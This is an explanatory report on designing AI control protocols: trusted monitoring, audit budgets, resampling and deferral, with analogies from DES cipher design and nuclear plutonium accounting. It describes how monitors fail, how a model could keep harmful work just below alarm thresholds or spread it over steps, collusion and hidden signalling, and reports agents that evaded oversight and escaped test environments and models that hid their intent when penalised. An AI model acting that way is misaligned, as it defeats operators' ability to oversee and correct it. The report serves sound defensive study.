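# How specific attack strategies shape the design of AI control protocols

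## What is an AI control protocol, and what does it defend against?

An AI control protocol is a set of rules for getting useful work out of an AI model that might be working against its operators. The rules specify who or what checks each piece of work, and when the operators change it, ask for it again or block it. The untrusted model does the work. It is capable, but its operators cannot rule out that it is working against them. They usually also run a trusted model, which is usually weaker and which they are confident is not working against them. A monitor rates how suspicious a piece of work is, and it can be a model, an ordinary program or a person. People can closely check only a small share of the work, which is called the audit budget.

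In the usual setting, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor) is given a list of changes to make to a company's software. Under a very simple protocol, a trusted model scores each finished change from 0 to 100 for suspiciousness. Changes that score below 90 go straight into use, and an engineer reads the rest.

Calling a model "untrusted" describes what the operators know about it and doesn't imply that they have caught it misbehaving. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026, while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". A model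 with either rating is untrusted in this sense. Security engineers call a component "trusted" when its failure would break the security policy, whether or not it deserves trust. A trusted monitor is trusted in both this sense and the ordinary one, since the operators have confidence in it and the protocol fails if they are wrong.

### Why developers use a model they do not fully trust

Developers need a control protocol only when the trusted model, usually the weaker one, can't do the job itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes developers increasingly giving their most capable models safety-critical tasks and parts of their own AI research. Commercial pressure explains much of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes deployment decisions to economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation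 that early adopters will keep a lasting advantage. It adds that the same pressures can lead companies to cut back on expensive or time-consuming safeguards. A protocol that blocks all of the model's work is safe but useless, so designers have to justify any loss of speed or quality, and any staff time, that each feature entails.

Developers cannot yet rely on making the model trustworthy, because alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals and behaviour, is still an open scientific problem. Having people read everything the model writes is also not enough. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argues that a person cannot practically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. OpenAI used a second language model to do the reading. Human reviewers also tend to defer to automated systems, which weakens their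 review even when they have time for it.

Several incidents in 2026 made the need for monitoring more concrete. Charnock and colleagues report that weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment let agents evade oversight, leave their test environments and reach outside systems. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes the agents in these incidents as pursuing their objectives by any means available. This differs considerably from plotting against their operators, but an operator who sees only the actions may have trouble telling the two apart and has reason to stop both.

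### What a protocol does with a piece of work

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reads the untrusted model's work and rates how suspicious it looks. It may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Work that scores above a cut-off goes to a person or to one of the measures below.

Resampling means asking the model to do the same task again and using or comparing the new answers. If the model misbehaves only occasionally, a second attempt will often be harmless, and a large difference between attempts is itself a warning sign. Resampling takes extra computing time and does little against a model that does the same harmful thing on every attempt.

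In deferral, a trusted model edits or redoes a suspicious piece of work. The result is safer but often lower in quality because the trusted model is less capable, which gives operators a reason to defer only a small share of tasks. Deferral resembles the Simplex design in control engineering, in which a simple, well-verified controller takes over from a complex one.

In paraphrasing, a trusted model rewords a text while keeping its meaning. This tends to remove anything that depended on the exact wording. Paraphrasing suits prose better than code, where a small change of wording can break the program.

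All four depend on when the check happens. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied older methods of safety analysis to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. It found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective. Help Net Security's trade-press account of the study, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), gives the example of OpenAI's monitor, which covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic but delivers its review about 30 minutes later. By then a colleague may already have merged the code. Such monitoring can help the company find and repair harm, but preventing harm requires a rule that holds the work until it has been reviewed.

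### What 20 audits a day can catch

Suppose the untrusted model completes 1,000 tasks a day, engineers have time to audit 20 of them (an audit budget of 2%), and an audit always reveals any harm. Engineers who picked tasks at random would catch 2% of the harmful ones. A monitor can improve on that by ranking the day's tasks by how suspicious they look, so that the engineers audit the top 20.

The budget now sets the alarm threshold. Nobody has to decide how suspicious is too suspicious, because the cut-off falls wherever the twentieth-highest score falls. In symbols, let *p* be the share of tasks that are harmful, *D(t)* the share of harmful tasks that score above a cut-off *t*, and *F(t)* the share of innocent tasks that do. The engineers use exactly their budget when

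*p* · *D(t)* + (1 − *p*) · *F(t)* = 20/1,000.

When harmful tasks are rare, *p* is close to zero and the equation reduces to *F(t)* ≈ 2%. The threshold is then the score that 2% of innocent tasks exceed, and it barely depends on how bad the harmful work is.

How much harm this catches depends on how well the monitor separates the two kinds of task. This example assumes that the scores of innocent tasks follow a bell curve, and that the scores of harmful tasks follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. That is a respectable monitor, which would score a random harmful task higher than a random innocent one about 92% of the time. With one harmful task a day among the 1,000, the averages are as follows.

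| Chance of catching the harmful task | Audits needed per day | Innocent tasks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 20 | 19 or 20 |
| 75% | 93 | 92 |
| 90% | 237 | 236 |
| 95% | 362 | 361 |

With the actual budget of 20 audits, the monitor misses the harmful task slightly more often than it catches it. To catch 90%, the company would need about twelve times as many audits, with roughly 500 more false alarms for each additional harmful task caught. A better monitor, if one is available, would be a much more efficient way to improve detection. If the gap between the curves were three standard deviations instead of two, the same 20 audits would catch about 82%.

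The rarity of harmful tasks also makes the engineers' job harder. If one turns up only once in 100 days, they will read about 4,200 tasks for every harmful one they catch. People who have found nothing in months start to doubt that the reading is worthwhile. Help Net Security mentions this as one way oversight erodes, with staff trimming monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real.

Published figures from developers show the same limit on human review at a larger scale. After discovering that some of its models had reached the internet during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those, and the search identified four incidents, all of which the company had already found. Anthropic deliberately made the first stage broad, so the ratio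 of flags to incidents doesn't measure how good its monitors are. But there were too many flags for people to review them all. In the company's routine monitoring, human reviewers got through roughly thirty summaries a week, as Help Net Security reported in June 2026.

Machine monitoring is also limited. According to figures that rud.is takes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic monitored all of one category of internal agent traffic, 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.02% of the traffic that fits no other category. After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

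The example is too favorable to the defender because it assumes that the two bell curves stay fixed, as they would if harmful tasks were accidents. An untrusted model that is working against its operators may adapt to the monitor, and its work only has to look less suspicious than the twentieth most suspicious task of the day. The 47% therefore applies to an opponent that makes no effort to avoid the monitor.

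### The two problems in the Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports the results of a May 2026 AI safety meeting in Singapore, attended by more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries. It defines control broadly as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary, which includes filtering unsafe text from a chatbot's answers. Control protocols address what the paper treats as a separate and harder problem, controlling highly capable systems that may try to undermine the controls.

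They identify a need for research on monitoring that stays reliable when the system tries to evade it. In the example, the gap of two standard deviations depends on both the monitor and the monitored model, so changes to the model, including training, can shrink it. In the Consensus, Bengio and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor's ratings risks making the monitor less reliable. OpenAI had already found in 2025 that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent. A detection rate measured before such training may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

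The other problem is that the overseers' own alignment is "itself unverified". The Consensus describes this gap as growing more serious because developers increasingly use AI for internal research and safety oversight. Its research priorities include having people work with "relatively trusted weaker systems" to monitor "untrusted smarter systems". Operators may trust a weak model because they doubt that it could carry out a deception, or because it has behaved well in tests, but neither reason amounts to proof. The problem is already a practical one, since Claude did the second round of reading when Anthropic searched its own test and training transcripts.

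The paper also cautions that methods for overseeing very capable systems don't only serve safety, because developers could use them to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says the field of AI control "remains nascent".

### Four kinds of attack, known mostly by analogy

Four kinds of misbehaviour put different parts of a protocol under strain:

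- In a distributed attack, the model divides harm into steps that each look harmless.
- In collusion, a monitor fails to report a model because the two are cooperating.
- In hidden signalling, also called steganography, a model conceals a message in ordinary-looking output.
- In a timing attack, the model chooses the moment to misbehave.

The list partly overlaps with what practitioners worry about. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow, persistent, undramatic attempts and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. The first resembles a distributed attack, and the second resembles collusion but is broader. Arora's other two examples, agents that edit their own activity logs and agents that use an authorised tool in an unintended way, have more to do with record-keeping and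 permissions. This is one expert's judgement, and Arora gave no miss rates.

From here on, this report describes attacks on AI oversight only by kind, without explaining how a model would carry one out. The detailed evidence comes from older fields that have documented the same problems: cryptography, nuclear accounting, auditing, inspection theory and fault-tolerant engineering. Conclusions about AI therefore rest partly on analogy, and the analogies are uneven. A nuclear plant can weigh its uranium, but no instrument measures how harmful a computer program is. However, an operator can rerun a model under roughly the same conditions to see whether its output changes, which a bank cannot do with a clerk.

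### Invention, adoption and adjustment

An attack can shape a defensive feature in three ways. The strongest is invention, where someone describes an attack and someone else thinks of a new defence. In adoption, the defence already exists, perhaps in another field or for another purpose, and operators start using it because of the attack. In adjustment, operators change a numerical setting of a feature they already use, such as a threshold, a sampling rate or how far back a monitor looks.

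The company with 20 audits shows why invention, adoption and adjustment need separate treatment. Suppose its engineers read a description of models that keep their work just below the alarm threshold, and respond by giving five of the 20 audits to tasks picked at random. Their chance of catching the harmful task in the example falls from 47% to about 43%, while the chance of auditing a task that the monitor ranks as harmless rises from zero to about one in 200. The attack has changed the protocol, but the engineers didn't invent random sampling, which auditors used long before anyone worried about AI models. The change is adoption if the engineers had never sampled at random before, and adjustment if they already gave two audits a day to random picks.

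Ranking the queue would make sense even without the threat of an attack. An honest model that makes mistakes would also produce more work than 20 audits can cover, so a sensible manager would have the engineers check the most doubtful tasks first.

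## How can we tell whether a defence exists because of a particular attack?

Many defensive features are harder to classify than a ranked audit queue, because a feature can protect against an attack that its designers never thought of. Three tests help:

- What did the designers record? A design note that names the attack is the most direct evidence, provided that somebody wrote it at the time.
- What happens when someone removes the feature? If the attack becomes much easier, the feature protects against it. The designers may still have included it for another reason.
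- Did the feature exist before anyone knew of the attack? If so, the attack can't have prompted its invention, although it may have prompted its adoption elsewhere or an adjustment of its settings.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, is a good test case. Its full specification has been public since 1975, and one of its designers later explained which attack the team had in mind.

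### How DES uses its lookup tables

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit secret key. It splits each block into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round, a scrambling function takes one half and 48 of the key bits, and the cipher combines the result with the other half using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

The scrambling function first stretches its 32 bits to 48 by using some of them twice. It XORs these with the key bits and cuts the result into eight groups of six. Each group then goes to its own S-box, a lookup table with 64 entries that replaces six bits with four. The first S-box, for example, turns 000000 into 1110. Finally, a fixed shuffle rearranges the 32 output bits.

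The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear. In a linear cipher, every output bit would be the XOR of some of the input and key bits, and an attacker with a few messages could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The security of DES therefore depends on the 512 entries in the S-box tables. IBM published these entries without fully explaining how it had chosen them. Smid and Branstad (1988) recount in *The Data Encryption Standard* that critics suspected a "trap door", which might let whoever chose the tables break the cipher while everyone else could not.

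### How differential cryptanalysis works

Differential cryptanalysis is an attack that compares the encryptions of two similar messages. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in particular bits and gets a machine holding the secret key to encrypt both. Just before an S-box, the cipher XORs the bits of each message, *a* and *b*, with the same unknown key bits *k*. The difference between the two inputs is then

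(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key has cancelled out. The attacker doesn't know what enters the table, but does know how the two inputs differ.

For any given input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. If a table produced all 16 possible output differences equally often, each would come from two pairs. Real tables are less even. In the first S-box, the input difference 110100 can produce only eight output differences, and one of these, 0010, comes from eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

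Everything in the round except the S-boxes is linear, so the attacker can calculate exactly where the predicted difference goes next, then guess again. A series of such guesses is a pattern. When two encrypted messages show the difference that the pattern predicts at the end, they probably followed it throughout, which reveals some of the key. If the pattern holds for one pair in N, the attacker must try roughly N pairs. The attacker only has to guess at "active" S-boxes, those whose two inputs differ, because identical inputs always give identical outputs.

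### Which design rules answer the attack?

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives the designers' own account. Don Coppersmith had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, where the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The paper lists eight criteria for the S-boxes and three for the shuffle. Coppersmith explains S-1 and S-2 without referring to the attack. The other entries in the right-hand column below are judgements based on what each rule does.

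| Criterion | Requirement | Reason to want it without this attack |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Six bits in, four bits out | The largest size that let DES fit on one chip in 1974 |
| S-2 | No output bit is close to a linear function of the input bits | A nearly linear cipher is weak in general |
| S-3 | With the two outer input bits fixed, each of the 16 outputs appears exactly once | All outputs occur equally often |
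| S-4, S-5 | Changing one input bit, or both middle bits, changes at least two output bits | Small changes spread quickly |
| S-6 | Inputs that differ in the first two bits and agree in the last two give different outputs | None obvious |
| S-7 | For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs share an output difference | None obvious |
| S-8 | The arrangement of the tables makes differences in three neighbouring tables unlikely to vanish together | None obvious |

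S-2 and S-7 are at opposite ends of this range. A designer who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis would still want S-2. S-7 counts pairs of inputs by their differences, which matters mainly to a designer who expects an attacker to do the same. It gives an attacker who predicts the output difference from the input difference at most a one-in-four chance of being right.

The rules for spreading changes make the attack depend on chance at many S-boxes. If only one S-box is active in a round, S-4 or S-5 ensures that at least two of its output bits differ. The shuffle sends those bits to different S-boxes, so the rounds just before and after must contain at least two active S-boxes between them. Using similar arguments, Coppersmith found that a pattern must average at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round, with one exception.

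### How much protection the rules guarantee

If the bets are independent, a pattern with *n* active S-boxes succeeds with a probability of at most (1/4)^*n*. Over 16 rounds, *n* is at least 16 × 1.6 = 25.6, so the probability is at most

(1/4)^25.6 = 2^−51.2,

or about one in 2.6 million billion. Independence is a simplification, as Coppersmith acknowledges, but one that makes little difference to the outcome.

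The best published attack of this kind, in Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), did slightly better than the 16-round figure, needing about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages. This was partly because its pattern had to hold for only 13 rounds. The attack got past the first round without needing extra messages and worked backwards through the last two. For 13 rounds, the same calculation gives 20.8 active S-boxes and a limit of 2^−41.6, which would allow an attack with about three trillion messages.

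They also used the exception to the 1.6 average. In their pattern, three neighbouring S-boxes are active in every second round and none in the rounds between. Thirteen rounds then contain only 18 active S-boxes, and S-7 alone would permit a probability as high as (1/4)^18 = 2^−36. IBM had added S-8 to deal with this case. In the finished tables, the chance of getting through one active round is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234,

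where S-7 would have allowed 1/64. Six active rounds at 1/234 give 2^−47.2, about 2,400 times less than S-7 permits. This explains the 2^47 messages, and it shows that the designers had found the attacker's best route and narrowed it.

Trying all 2^56 keys takes more encryptions, but an attacker can do that on their own equipment. The chosen-message attack requires the victim's machine to encrypt 2^47 messages, so Coppersmith considered it infeasible.

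### What happens when someone changes the tables

Biham and Shamir tried the removal test by modifying DES and attacking the result. The table below adds how long a single DES chip would take to encrypt the messages at 45 million bits per second, the top speed that Smid and Branstad reported in 1988.

| Change to DES | Chosen messages needed | Encryption time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^47 | 6.3 years |
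| Random tables that still obey S-3 | 2^44 to 2^48 | 9.5 months to 12.7 years |
| The original tables in a bad order | 2^38 | 4.5 days |
| One entry changed in one table | 2^33 | 3.4 hours |
| Tables with perfectly even output differences | 2^26 | 95 seconds |
| Completely random tables | 2^21 | 3 seconds |

Replacing the DES S-boxes with random ones cuts the work needed for differential cryptanalysis by a factor of about 67 million. Changing one of their 512 entries cuts it by a factor of about 16,000. In Biham and Shamir's example, the change gives two inputs that differ in a single middle bit the same output. A difference can then be cancelled within one S-box, so the attacker has to rely on chance in only one of every two rounds.

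The table also suggests that one rule, S-3, accounts for most of the result. Random tables that obey only S-3 are often nearly as strong as IBM's, and sometimes stronger, at least against the attacks that Biham and Shamir found. But a designer could want S-3 for other reasons, since Biham and Shamir point out that tables with uneven outputs are open to attacks that don't use differences. Even the feature that matters most against an attack may therefore exist for another reason.

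Designing against an attack after hearing only its outline can make a system weaker, as the result for perfectly even tables shows. After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several researchers proposed S-boxes in which every output difference was equally likely, a change that would have made DES about two million times easier to attack. One of those equally likely differences is zero, which means that the two messages become identical again at that point. The even tables allow this one time in 16, whereas S-3 rules it out when only one S-box is active.

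### An attack can be on record without being public

The third test gives the wrong answer for DES if the dates come from publications. The government published the S-boxes in March 1975, and a full description of differential cryptanalysis did not appear until 1990. Judging by those dates, the attack could not have influenced the S-boxes. But according to Coppersmith, IBM's team knew about the attack about 16 years before the public did, so it could have. The test should use the date when the designers learned of the attack, which outsiders may not find out for decades.

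Even the private dates are too coarse to show whether the team knew of the attack before it designed DES. Coppersmith puts both the design and the team's knowledge of the attack at around 1974. There is some indirect evidence that the knowledge came first from Lucifer, the cipher that IBM had developed a few years earlier and then improved to make DES. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of Lucifer with 24 pairs of encrypted messages, while an eight-round version of DES took about 16,000 messages. The two ciphers differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the team having learned something important between the two designs.

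Coppersmith says the team kept quiet because the technique worked against many ciphers. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, the team concluded that describing the design would reveal the technique and weaken the United States' advantage over other countries. Some of the rules became public anyway, and Biham and Shamir's list of these includes S-4, S-5 and S-6, but not S-7 or S-8. A reader could therefore know that certain inputs must give different outputs without knowing the reason.

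This secrecy hurt designers elsewhere. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, which is also a simple case for the three tests because the events were public. After a cryptographer broke the four-round version, the designers doubled the number of rounds. Biham and Shamir then broke the eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages, after which the designers let users choose the number of rounds and offered a longer key. In the terms used for control protocols, most of these changes were adjustments.

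Recording an attack and publishing it are separate decisions. A company that deploys an untrusted model can describe an attack in its internal design notes and set its alarm threshold accordingly, without telling anyone outside. Its protocol then depends on a written attack that outsiders can't find in the literature.

### The attack that IBM had not prepared for

In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric presented linear cryptanalysis, a different way to break DES. The attacker looks for places where the cipher behaves almost linearly. *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) reports that the most useful one is in the fifth S-box. One of its input bits equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, where an unbiased table would give 32. An attacker who assumes they differ will be right 81% of the time.

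The attacker links such relations across the rounds until they connect bits of the message and the encrypted text to bits of the key. If *n* independent relations hold with probabilities 1/2 + *e*₁, 1/2 + *e*₂ and so on, the combined relation holds with probability

1/2 + 2^(*n*−1) × *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *eₙ*.

For a three-round version of DES, using the relation in the fifth S-box twice gives a probability of 1/2 + 2 × (20/64)² ≈ 0.70. For the full cipher, the probability differs from 1/2 by only about one in 3.5 million. The number of messages needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, and Matsui estimated it at about 2^47 for the full cipher.

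Biham and Shamir needed the same number of messages, but Matsui's attacker only has to know the messages rather than choose them, which is easier to arrange. Matsui soon improved the attack. Schneier (1994), in *Linear Cryptanalysis of DES*, reported a version that needed 2^43 messages and broke the cipher in 50 days on 12 workstations. Junod (2001), in *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack*, still described linear cryptanalysis as the most powerful attack on DES. Junod ran it 21 times and found that it took less computation than Matsui had expected.

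The weakness in the fifth S-box lies just outside the designers' rules. Rule S-2 covers each output bit separately, but Matsui's relation combines all four. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule covering every combination would have helped, but "to the best of my recollection" it was not among the criteria. The order of the S-boxes has a similar gap. According to Matsui (1995), in *On correlation between the order of S-boxes and the strength of DES*, the order is well chosen against differential cryptanalysis, though not the best possible, but is "a very weak choice" against linear cryptanalysis. Rearranging the same tables would have strengthened DES.

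De Meyer and Vaudenay's *DES S-box Generator* shows that IBM could have reduced this weakness to linear attacks without losing strength against differential attacks, which it knew about. Their program took about a minute to produce eight new tables that obey all of Coppersmith's criteria and resist both attacks better than the originals. By their calculations, the new tables make the best differential pattern over 13 rounds about 54 times rarer and weaken the best linear relation over 16 rounds by a similar factor. The most likely explanation for the original tables is that IBM's designers were not looking for linear weaknesses of this kind.

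A defence tuned against one attack may therefore not stop the next. The general rule, S-2, did carry over to some extent, since Coppersmith credits it with helping DES resist an attack that its designers had apparently not foreseen. More rounds or larger tables would also have helped. This suggests testing a control protocol's monitor on kinds of sabotage that its designers did not use to tune it.

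### How far to trust recollections from 20 years later

Coppersmith's paper is the main evidence for the first test, but it has weaknesses. It was published two decades after the events and reproduces no design notes from 1974, and Coppersmith relies on memory for at least one important point. One of the paper's stated purposes was to dispel the suspicion of a trap door, and Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about the cipher. When Biham and Shamir asked whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack the team had known, Coppersmith refused to answer.

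Older documents confirm part of the account. At a government workshop on the mathematics of DES in 1976, the designers said that some of their criteria were classified and outlined many of the others. Smid and Branstad reported this in 1988, before the attack was public, so nobody could yet have fitted the story to it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) adds IBM's explanation that NSA's testing had produced sensitive information, which the agency asked IBM not to discuss. These sources show that there was a secret, but neither identifies it. The Senate staff also placed the workshop in September 1977, a year later than the organisers did in their *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), so even documents from the time can get simple facts wrong.

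The best check is the tables themselves, because nobody could revise them after 1975. De Meyer and Vaudenay measured all eight and found that each one is exactly at the S-7 limit of 8 pairs in 32. This is weak evidence of design, because a random table would stay within that limit about nine times in ten. S-6 provides much stronger evidence, because only about one random table in 3,500 would satisfy it, and the chance that eight random tables all would is less than one in 10^28. Somebody deliberately imposed this rule, and its odd form makes sense for a designer who was tracing differences between neighbouring S-boxes.

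The S-box tables don't show who was responsible for the protection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the account that NSA's Dickie George gave at a security conference in 2011, reported in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He said, "We had to change the S-boxes", so that they would withstand practical attacks. George had spent a year reconstructing the history from notes of the time, and said that different teams' notes did not always agree. If he is right, IBM may have adopted some of the protection from NSA, and Coppersmith's paper alone cannot establish that IBM invented it.

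## What must change when harm is spread over many small steps?

In the company with 20 audits a day, a mild doubt about one task has no effect on how the monitor scores the next. An attack spread over many steps can therefore keep every step below the alarm threshold. The operators can respond by adding up the evidence across steps, or by capping the total harm that any series of steps could do, whether or not anyone suspects that series.

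Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on adding up evidence, because someone could steal a bomb's worth of plutonium a little at a time. The clearest theory of how to cap the total comes from database privacy, where thousands of individually harmless questions can together expose a secret.

### How a plant notices missing plutonium

A plant that processes plutonium as liquids and powders can't count it like boxes in a warehouse. It measures what it holds at regular intervals and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

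MUF = (opening inventory + inputs − outputs) − closing inventory.

If a plant starts with 40 kg, receives 4 kg and ships 3 kg, it should have 41 kg. If it finds 40.2 kg, the MUF is 0.8 kg.

The missing 0.8 kg may never have existed, because every measurement has some error. Safeguards statisticians usually write a measured value as the true value × (1 + *r* + *s*). The random error *r* changes with every measurement, while the systematic error *s* stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. Together these errors give the MUF a standard deviation, σ. According to Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, the accounting system raises an alarm when the MUF exceeds a threshold of two to three σ.

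The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear plants, looks for diversion. For countries whose entire nuclear programme is under safeguards, it defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Diversion can be abrupt, happening within hours or days, or protracted, continuing over many accounting periods.

*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes a common goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in the plant's material balance, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at 1.65σ, and a loss must be another 1.65σ above that to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. To detect an 8 kg loss, the plant therefore needs σ to be below about 2.4 kg. Large plants can't achieve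 this. If 800 kg passes through in a year and the measurement error is 0.5% of that, σ is 4 kg. A loss of 8 kg over the year is then only 2σ, which a test of the annual balance would detect about 64% of the time.

### The same loss, taken at once or over 16 periods

Suppose a plant's measurement errors are independent from one period to the next, and a thief takes 4σ of material. If the thief takes it all in one period, an inspector who tests only that period, with a 5% false-alarm rate, will catch the loss about 99% of the time. But the inspector doesn't know which period to test, so the table compares two ways to cover 16 periods with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

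| Test | Chance of catching 4σ taken in one period | Chance of catching 4σ spread evenly over 16 periods |
|---|---|---|
| A separate test for each period | 90% | 10% |
| One test of the 16-period total | 26% | 26% |

With separate tests, the 5% has to cover all 16, so each test can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.32%. This puts the threshold at 2.73σ. A thief who takes a quarter of σ each period raises the chance of an alarm in that period from 0.32% to 0.66%, and over 16 periods this adds up to

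1 − (1 − 0.0066)^16 ≈ 10%.

The cumulative test adds up all 16 balances. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is √16 × σ = 4σ. The whole loss equals one such standard deviation, so the chance of an alarm is Φ(1 − 1.645) ≈ 26%, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below *x* standard deviations.

Adding up losses across periods becomes more advantageous the longer the thief continues. A steady loss accumulates in proportion to the number of periods, while the combined effect of independent errors grows only with the square root of that number. After 173 periods at the same rate, the cumulative test would catch the thief 95% of the time, while separate tests would have improved only from 10% to 12%.

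For 16 periods, 26% is also the best result that any test can guarantee. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) treat the problem as a contest in which the inspector chooses a test and the thief then chooses the pattern of losses that the test is least likely to catch. The inspector does best by testing the overall balance and ignoring the intermediate ones. If errors are independent and equal in size, a thief facing an inspector who guesses the pattern correctly does best by spreading the loss evenly.

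A better formula therefore can't raise the guaranteed detection rate, but better instruments can. Halving the measurement error would increase it from 26% to 64%. Accepting more false alarms would also help, but the inspector would need a false-alarm rate of 20% to catch the thief 56% of the time, and 61% to catch the thief 90% of the time.

Measuring more often doesn't improve the guarantee either. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, dividing a year into months can reduce the chance of detecting a protracted loss. The same is true of dividing a plant into smaller areas. Smaller units do help inspectors determine where and when material went missing, and frequent balances let them detect abrupt losses sooner.

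An inspector who worries about both kinds of theft can split the 5% false-alarm rate between the two tests. With 2.5% for the separate tests and 2.5% for the cumulative test, the inspector has at least an 85% chance of catching the abrupt loss and at least a 17% chance of catching the spread-out loss. Each additional test helps less because all the tests must share the same 5%.

### Why real balances aren't independent

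The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. If the plant measures it 1 kg too high, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will be 1 kg too low in the first period and 1 kg too high in the second. When inventory errors are much larger than the errors in inputs and outputs, the MUFs of consecutive periods therefore have a correlation close to −0.5.

This helps the cumulative test. When the inspector adds up the balances, each intermediate inventory appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its error cancels. Only the errors in the first and last inventories and in the inputs and outputs remain.

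Systematic errors have the opposite effect, because an instrument that reads slightly high this month will probably read slightly high next month. Bonner and colleagues give the variance of a sum of *n* measured items as

*n*² × σ_S² + *n* × σ_R²,

where σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of the systematic and random errors in one measurement. Over many periods the *n*² term dominates, and the noise grows as fast as a steady loss does. If the thief takes no more per period than the typical systematic error, the total loss never exceeds one standard deviation, however long the inspector keeps adding.

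Avenhaus and colleagues calculated how measurement errors add up in a model plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of nuclear fuel a year. The error in a single period had a standard deviation of 4 kg of plutonium. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of the total over 60 periods would be about 31 kg. Their results imply about 155 kg, because they assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments, so some errors carried over from one period to the next. Even the best test would catch a loss of 50 kg spread evenly over the 60 periods only 9% of the time, although 50 kg is more than six times the 8 kg that inspectors hope to detect.

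### Page's test and the problem of a bad baseline

Inspectors can use the correlations to predict each balance from the earlier ones. They then subtract the prediction from the actual balance and divide the remainder by its standard deviation. Suppose neighbouring balances have a correlation of −0.48 and the first balance is one standard deviation above zero. The inspectors then expect the second to be 0.48 standard deviations below zero. A second balance of exactly zero would look normal on its own, but it is higher than they expected.

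Page's test adds up these transformed balances, *y*, as follows:

*P*_new = max(0, *P*_old + *y* − *k*).

The test raises an alarm when *P* exceeds a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and transformed balances of 0.9, 0.7, −0.6, 1.1 and 0.8, the values of *P* are 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Because *P* can't fall below zero, a thief can't use a long run of low balances to hide a later theft.

The value of *k* determines how small a drift the test will accumulate. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) recommends setting *k* to half the size of the loss the inspector wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. A small *k* works better for protracted losses and a large *k* for abrupt ones, so some inspectors run two versions of the test at once. The threshold *h* controls the false-alarm rate.

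Bonner and colleagues compared several tests in 100,000 simulated years of 12 periods each. The results below are for a plant with a large inventory, where neighbouring balances had a correlation of −0.48. The steady loss was 0.3σ per period, and the abrupt loss was 3σ in a single period.

| Test | Steady loss | Abrupt loss in period 1 | Abrupt loss in period 6 | Abrupt loss in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
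| Separate balances | 7% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Cumulative total | 26% | 91% | 64% | 18% |
| Page's test, transformed balances | 71% | 82% | 99% | 56% |
| Two Page's tests, transformed balances | 74% | 83% | 98% | 80% |
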